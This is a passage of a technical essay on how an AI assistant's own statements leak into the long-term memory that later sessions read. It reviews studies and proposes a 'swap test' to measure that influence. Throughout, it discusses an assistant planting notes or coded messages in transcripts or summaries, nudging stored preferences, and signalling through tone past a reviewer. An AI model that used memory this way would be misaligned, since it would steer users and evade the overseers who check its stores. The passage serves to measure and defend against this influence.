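All ten systems in the full comparison did worse on questions about the assistant's words than on questions about the user's. This gap has little effect on the overall score because questions about the assistant's words make up only 11% of the benchmark. Memobase beat Zep overall despite getting fewer than a quarter of those questions right. The low scores of Memobase and Mem0 are consistent with storing little of what the assistant says, but the scores alone don't establish the cause.

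The two MemReader models' scores differed by only one question out of 56, even though one accepts the assistant's statements only after the user responds to them and the other learned to treat both speakers alike. The models also differ in size and training, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two rules, but it suggests that a developer can exclude statements the user ignored without losing many useful answers.

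JustMem's results support leaving the assistant's replies out of the summary and keeping the transcripts searchable. The system opens the original conversation only when a question seems to need it, which raised the average amount of text it read per question from 910 tokens to 1,155. Opening a conversation for every question took 3,967 tokens and gave worse answers overall.

If later sessions can search the transcript, they can read the assistant's exact words, so the summarizer is not strictly the only writer. A note the assistant planted in a conversation could reach a later session intact whenever a question led the software back to that conversation, even if no summarizer would have copied it. However, the transcript labels who wrote each turn, so the later session can recognise the note as the assistant's.

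DyadMem tests the opposite omission, leaving out the user's information. It consists of 3,065 simulated relationships between a user and an assistant, with about 61,000 questions. In a comparison on 500 of these, Tao and colleagues had models build memories about the assistant from both sides' information or from the assistant's alone. Using both sides improved answers for 17 of 20 models, by an average of 3.2 percentage points for models with public weights and 3.7 for the others.

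The models in DyadMem were also best at recording memories about the assistant. They scored about 50% on the assistant's role and ways of working, 25% on facts the user had provided and 16% on shared events, using a measure that combines how many of the right memories a model stores with how many of its stored memories are right. Explicit rules are probably easier to recognise than facts scattered through a conversation. So summarizers may be better at storing "the assistant picks the guesthouse" than at storing the conversation in which the traveller or the assistant proposed it, and it matters a great deal which of them did.

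Later sessions may not correct such a mistake. In DyadMem, 84% of the memory deletions proposed by models with public weights were wrong, as were 78% of those proposed by the other models. A summarizer that revises the memory after every session may therefore delete true records of what the traveller wanted more often than false ones.

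## Ways to narrow and measure the influence that remains

Even when the summarizer is the only writer, some of what the assistant says gets into long-term memory. Developers can reduce this influence by restricting what a memory may contain, checking memories before later sessions use them, or changing the model that writes them. They can measure the influence that remains by changing only the assistant's turns and comparing the resulting memories.

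### Fixed fields and short limits

The tightest restriction is to have the summarizer fill in a form, choosing each field's value from a fixed list, with software rejecting anything else. This leaves no room for an instruction to the next session or a sentence copied from the assistant's recap, and it tightly limits how many bits can pass between sessions. But the form loses any information its designer didn't foresee. For example, a form for holiday bookings might well have no field for recording that the user's sister can't manage stairs.

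The allowed fields can also depend on who is speaking. Tao and colleagues' annotation rules for DyadMem let a user's turn produce only events, facts and details about the user, while an assistant's turn can't produce facts or details about the user. Each memory must be supported by its own turn, not by a later confirmation. Software can record who wrote each turn, so a system that processed turns one at a time could enforce the rule about speakers without trusting the summarizer. The assistant's recommendation of Ribeira could then never become the traveller's preference by itself, but her reply "I suppose so" still could, because the rules let annotators use the rest of the conversation to work out what a turn refers to.

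The best measurements are of a milder restriction, which is to make the stored prose shorter. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues planted three made-up secret codes in the user's turns of each of 500 chat histories. The memory system stored either the user's turns word for word, a list of key personal facts, or one sentence per session. The researchers then tried to extract the codes by asking for them directly, asking what the agent remembered about the user, and using a jailbreak prompt. They also asked ordinary questions that required knowledge of the user.

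| What the store kept | Codes recovered, Gemma 3 12B | Codes recovered, GPT-4o-mini | Personal questions answered, Gemma 3 12B | Personal questions answered, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's turns | 73% | 70% | 57% | 59% |
| Key facts | 29% | 28% | 52% | 54% |
| One sentence per session | 27% | 2% | 50% | 52% |

Storing key facts prevented about 60% of the leaks and lowered personalization by about five points. The drop was two points or less under a stricter count that checked separate facts within each answer.

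The summarizers had room for the codes but usually dropped them because nothing marked them as important. Each code was one of about 5.6 billion possible strings, or roughly 32 bits, and a single sentence can hold far more than that. Facts that survive rewording were recalled about as well from summaries as from the full turns, and the losses were mainly of exact strings.

Short summaries will probably do more against coded messages than against suggestions. A suggestion such as "She trusts the assistant's choices" would probably survive because it is easy to reword. Chen and colleagues didn't test codes in the assistant's turns, and their results may overstate how often such codes would get through, because a summarizer that looks for facts about the user is probably more likely to keep a code from the user's turns.

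### Links from each memory to its source

Linking each memory to the passage it came from mainly guards against storing claims that are unsupported or attributed to the wrong person. *Eywa* (Joshi, 2026) describes a system that saves the source text before any model interprets it and never rewrites it. A language model then proposes facts, and software accepts a fact only if it passes four checks. The fact must share enough wording with its source, and any exact values, such as dates and sums of money, must match. The person it concerns must appear in the passage or already be known to the system. The fact must also preserve any negation or uncertainty in the source.

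The check on wording should reject the proposed fact "Prefers to stay in Ribeira" if its source is "Thanks, I'll have a look". It might accept the fact if the traveller had instead asked whether Ribeira is noisy, because the name would then appear in both the question and the proposed fact.

In an audit, the checks rejected 11 of 132 proposed facts, usually because the facts had too little in common with the source or contained invented values. About two-thirds of the proposed facts had no exact value to check, so they depended on the looser tests. The audit doesn't show how many bad facts got through.

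Joshi states a further limit: "Provenance establishes source support, not external truth." If the traveller says that Ribeira is flat, the link shows only that she said so. A link from "prefers Porto" to "I suppose so" is also accurate, but the opinion came from the assistant's leading question just before it. To see that influence, a reviewer would need the link to open the whole exchange.

Links require the developer to keep the source text, which reduces users' privacy. They can also bring the assistant's exact words into later sessions, as searchable transcripts do. For some kinds of question, Eywa searches the original conversations and gives the answering model short excerpts, which might include the assistant's turns. A developer could avoid this by letting users and auditors, but not the assistant, follow the links.

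Links do make corrections easier, because they show which summaries came from a given transcript. When Chen and colleagues deleted a code from the raw record but not from the key facts, their probes still recovered it in 21% of cases with Gemma and 22% with GPT-4o-mini, about the same as when they deleted nothing. Cleaning the summaries as well reduced recovery to zero. The test used only 50 histories, but it suggests that deleting a transcript won't remove a planted note that has already reached the store. Someone also has to find and clean the summaries made from that transcript.

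### Review before adoption

A developer can also hold back a new store until a person or a second model has checked it. Claude Managed Agents makes this easy because a dream leaves the old store unchanged. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of agents that update their own memories and tools, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) treat proposing, selecting and committing an update as separate steps. The final step can also revise, ignore or quarantine the update. They argue that an update's success on one task is evidence that it is useful but doesn't give permission to use it more widely. By the same reasoning, a reviewer should reject the memory "she trusts the assistant's choices" if she never said so, even if it might make every later session quicker.

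Review can catch any problem visible in the text, including a suggestion recorded under the wrong name, but it is much worse at catching omissions. Comparing the new store with the old one reveals deleted lines, but not the absence of an instruction that the user first gave in the latest session. To notice that, the reviewer has to read the transcript or a separate list of the user's instructions.

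The main drawback of user review is the attention it takes. A user who has to approve memory changes after every session will probably stop reading them. Developers could limit review to changes that give the assistant more freedom, such as dropping a spending limit or recording a new preference about when to ask. Using a second model as the reviewer takes less human effort, but it may miss the same errors as the summarizer, so it should check each claim about the user against the transcript.

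One experiment suggests that it's better to catch errors before they enter the store than to repair them afterward. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) put a false statement into an assistant's reply early in a 15-turn conversation, then tried to undo the damage shortly before the third turn after that reply. Restoring the memory removed 70.2% of the remaining error, restoring the dialogue history removed 27.5%, and restoring both removed 98.3%. Correcting only the store was not enough because the false statement had already affected the conversation.

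*Jacobian-Causal Memory Control for Persistent Memory in Language Model Systems* (2026) notes that rolling back a memory can't undo effects that have already left the system. A booked room would be one example. The survey by Chen, Feng and colleagues finds little evidence on whether a repair still holds once an agent resumes updating itself.

### A summarizer from another laboratory

Using another company's model as the summarizer is meant to reduce the shared habits and blind spots that make a copy of the assistant predictable to it. As the studies of correlated errors showed, the evidence for this benefit is weak, and there is better evidence about the possible drawbacks.

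In an experiment in *Rosetta Memory*, seven models wrote notes for 34 questions from each of HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, two sets of questions that require combining several facts. Every model then answered the questions from each model's notes. Models scored 13.7 F1 points higher on HotpotQA with their own notes than with another model's, and 25.9 points higher on 2WikiMultihopQA.

Fu and colleagues used a similar design with long conversations and found no such advantage. Two differences might explain the conflict. Their readers could go back to the original conversation, while the readers in *Rosetta Memory* had only the notes. The writers in *Rosetta Memory* also had to leave out the final answer, which left more work for the reader. If later sessions see only the summary, a developer who switches laboratories should therefore expect some loss, but 34 questions per set are too few to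 estimate how much.

*Rosetta Memory* uses two small trained models to remove the advantage that models have when reading their own notes. One rewrites notes before the system stores them, and the other adapts them to the model about to read them. With both in place, average F1 nearly doubled on each set, reaching 57.3 and 75.1. But training taught the two models to imitate only the runs with the highest rewards. In a long-term memory, this would again teach a writer to produce whatever makes later sessions score well, and the store would have an additional writer.

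A different summarizer doesn't necessarily stop the assistant's habits from carrying over either. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) studied agents whose underlying model changes partway through the work, and found that the new model picks up behaviour from the old one's history. Qwen3.5-27B wrote all the summaries. Passing on a summary worked best when a stronger model replaced a weaker one, but passing on the raw history worked better when a weaker model replaced a stronger one. Suppressing the old model's habits didn't consistently help, because some of them were useful guidance. A safeguard that removed all of the assistant's influence would also remove that guidance.

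### The swap test

Developers can measure the remaining influence directly. The swap test takes one conversation and writes two versions of the assistant's turns. The user's turns U and the old store M stay the same. In version A, the assistant compares Lisbon and Porto evenly, and in version A* it pushes Porto. The tester runs the summarizer on both and compares

S(M, U, A) with S(M, U, A*)

Since only the assistant's turns differ, any systematic difference between the memory stores comes from them. The tester then starts a new session from each store, asks the assistant in each one to find somewhere to stay, and compares what it does.

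The user's replies have to make sense in both versions. "Thanks, I'll have a look" does, but "You've convinced me" doesn't. The test therefore leaves out the influence the assistant has by changing what the user says. Measuring that influence needs a separate test with simulated users.

#### Ordinary randomness

A summarizer can write different notes each time it reads the same transcript, so two stores may differ for reasons unrelated to the assistant. The control is to run the summarizer repeatedly on each version. Let q be the probability that a summary of A contains a particular line, and p the same probability for A*. A summary of A and a summary of A* disagree about the line with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two summaries of the same version disagree, averaged over the two versions, with probability p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Subtracting the second from the first leaves

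(p − q)²

This value is zero only if the assistant's turns don't affect how often the line appears. Adding it up over all the lines gives a score for the whole store, so the tester doesn't have to guess which line will change.

Using the same random draws for both versions reduces the noise further. *Jacobian-Causal Memory Control for Persistent Memory in Language Model Systems* recommends this for comparing runs with and without a change to memory, and calls for wider uncertainty intervals when the runs can't share randomness. The second stage of the test needs similar controls. *ConMem* (2026) generates answers with and without one memory under identical settings, and withholds the earlier conversation from both so that only the memory can make a difference. It judges separately whether the memory changed the answer, because answers vary between runs anyway.

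#### An invented example

Suppose, with invented numbers throughout, that the line "leaning towards Porto" appears in 20% of summaries after the even comparison and 70% after the assistant pushes Porto. Then 62% of the time, two summaries of different versions disagree on whether to include the line. Two summaries of the same version disagree 37% of the time on average, so most of the apparent difference is noise. The remaining 25 percentage points equal (0.7 − 0.2)².

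Suppose that in the next session the assistant lists only guesthouses in Porto 90% of the time if the store has the line and 20% if it doesn't. Pushing Porto in the first session should then raise the share of Porto-only lists by 35 points, from 34% to 69%. If the tester measures a rise of 50 points instead, the other 15 must come from something else in the summary, such as its tone. This would be a warning sign, because a person checking the store for that line would miss the extra influence. In the loan experiment in *MONA*, a model signalled the applicant's nationality through tone in much the same way.

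To find out whether shared weights matter, the tester repeats the first stage with two models, P and Q, in both roles.

| Assistant | Summarizer | Line appears after even comparison | Line appears after pushing Porto | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | P | 20% | 70% | 50 points |
| P | Q | 35% | 70% | 35 points |
| Q | P | 20% | 55% | 35 points |
| Q | Q | 35% | 80% | 45 points |

The average difference is 47.5 points when the two roles share weights and 35 when they don't, so sharing weights adds 12.5 points of influence. The transcripts in which P pushed Porto don't show this on their own, because both summarizers wrote the line 70% of the time. After an even comparison, Q wrote the line more often than P, whichever model was the assistant.

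With 100 summaries behind each percentage, the standard error of the 12.5-point estimate is about 6 points, so the result would be suggestive at best. Four times as many summaries would halve the error, but only for this conversation. The tester would need many conversations to draw general conclusions about P and Q.

The test also covers only the two versions the tester wrote, so a small effect doesn't show that the assistant has little control over the store. Testers could get closer to the largest possible effect by having a model search for the version that changes the store most.

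### How close published studies come

No published study appears to have run the whole test, but Xiao and colleagues come closest. They wrote 144 conversations and replaced the assistant's reply at the third turn with either a correct or a false one. The two versions differed in only one statement, with wording otherwise as similar as possible. The researchers chose independently which version to give the memory updater and which to give the model that simulated the user. This separated the error's effect through memory from its effect through the user's next question.

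The researchers kept only the conversations in which the false reply put the error into memory and the correct one didn't. This left 125 of the 144 for Qwen2.5-7B and 120 for OLMo3-7B, so a single false statement by the assistant entered memory at least 83% of the time. They use this to select conversations, but it is also a result for the first stage of the swap test. This system updated its memory after every turn, so the rate may be lower for a summarizer that runs once after a session.

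The error's effect on ordinary replies then faded. The error raised the share of replies containing it by 58 points for Qwen and 64 for OLMo after one turn, but by only 4 and 7 points after twelve turns. It lasted longer in the memory store and in answers to direct questions about it, so a developer who watched only ordinary replies would conclude too early that it was gone. Errors generally had more lasting effects through memory than through the user's questions. For Qwen, false preferences lasted longest.

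The study by Xiao and colleagues differs from the swap test in several ways. Replies and memory updates always used the model's most likely next token, which removes most randomness, so the results don't show how much stores vary in normal use. Distance was measured in turns within one conversation instead of across separate sessions. The planted errors were false statements, so the results don't cover recommendations that are merely one-sided. The study also didn't compare updaters that shared the assistant's weights with ones that didn't.

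*Remembered as Brief* uses nearly the same design as the swap test but changes the user's turn instead. Five models wrote notes on a chat with and without one passing remark by the user, then answered a question in a new session. When the user had made the remark, the notes recorded the trait behind it in 78% to 100% of cases, compared with at most 5% when the user hadn't. The remark affected the answers much less. It raised the rate of leaving out important information by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 for Haiku, and chance could explain the differences for the other three models.

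For Gemini, notes from the chat without the remark raised that rate from 16% with no memory to 27%. Including the remark raised it only about 3 points more. A tester who compared a session that had notes with the remark to one that had no memory would have attributed the whole 14-point increase to the remark. The second stage of the swap test should therefore compare sessions that start from two different memories, and include a session without memory only as an additional baseline.
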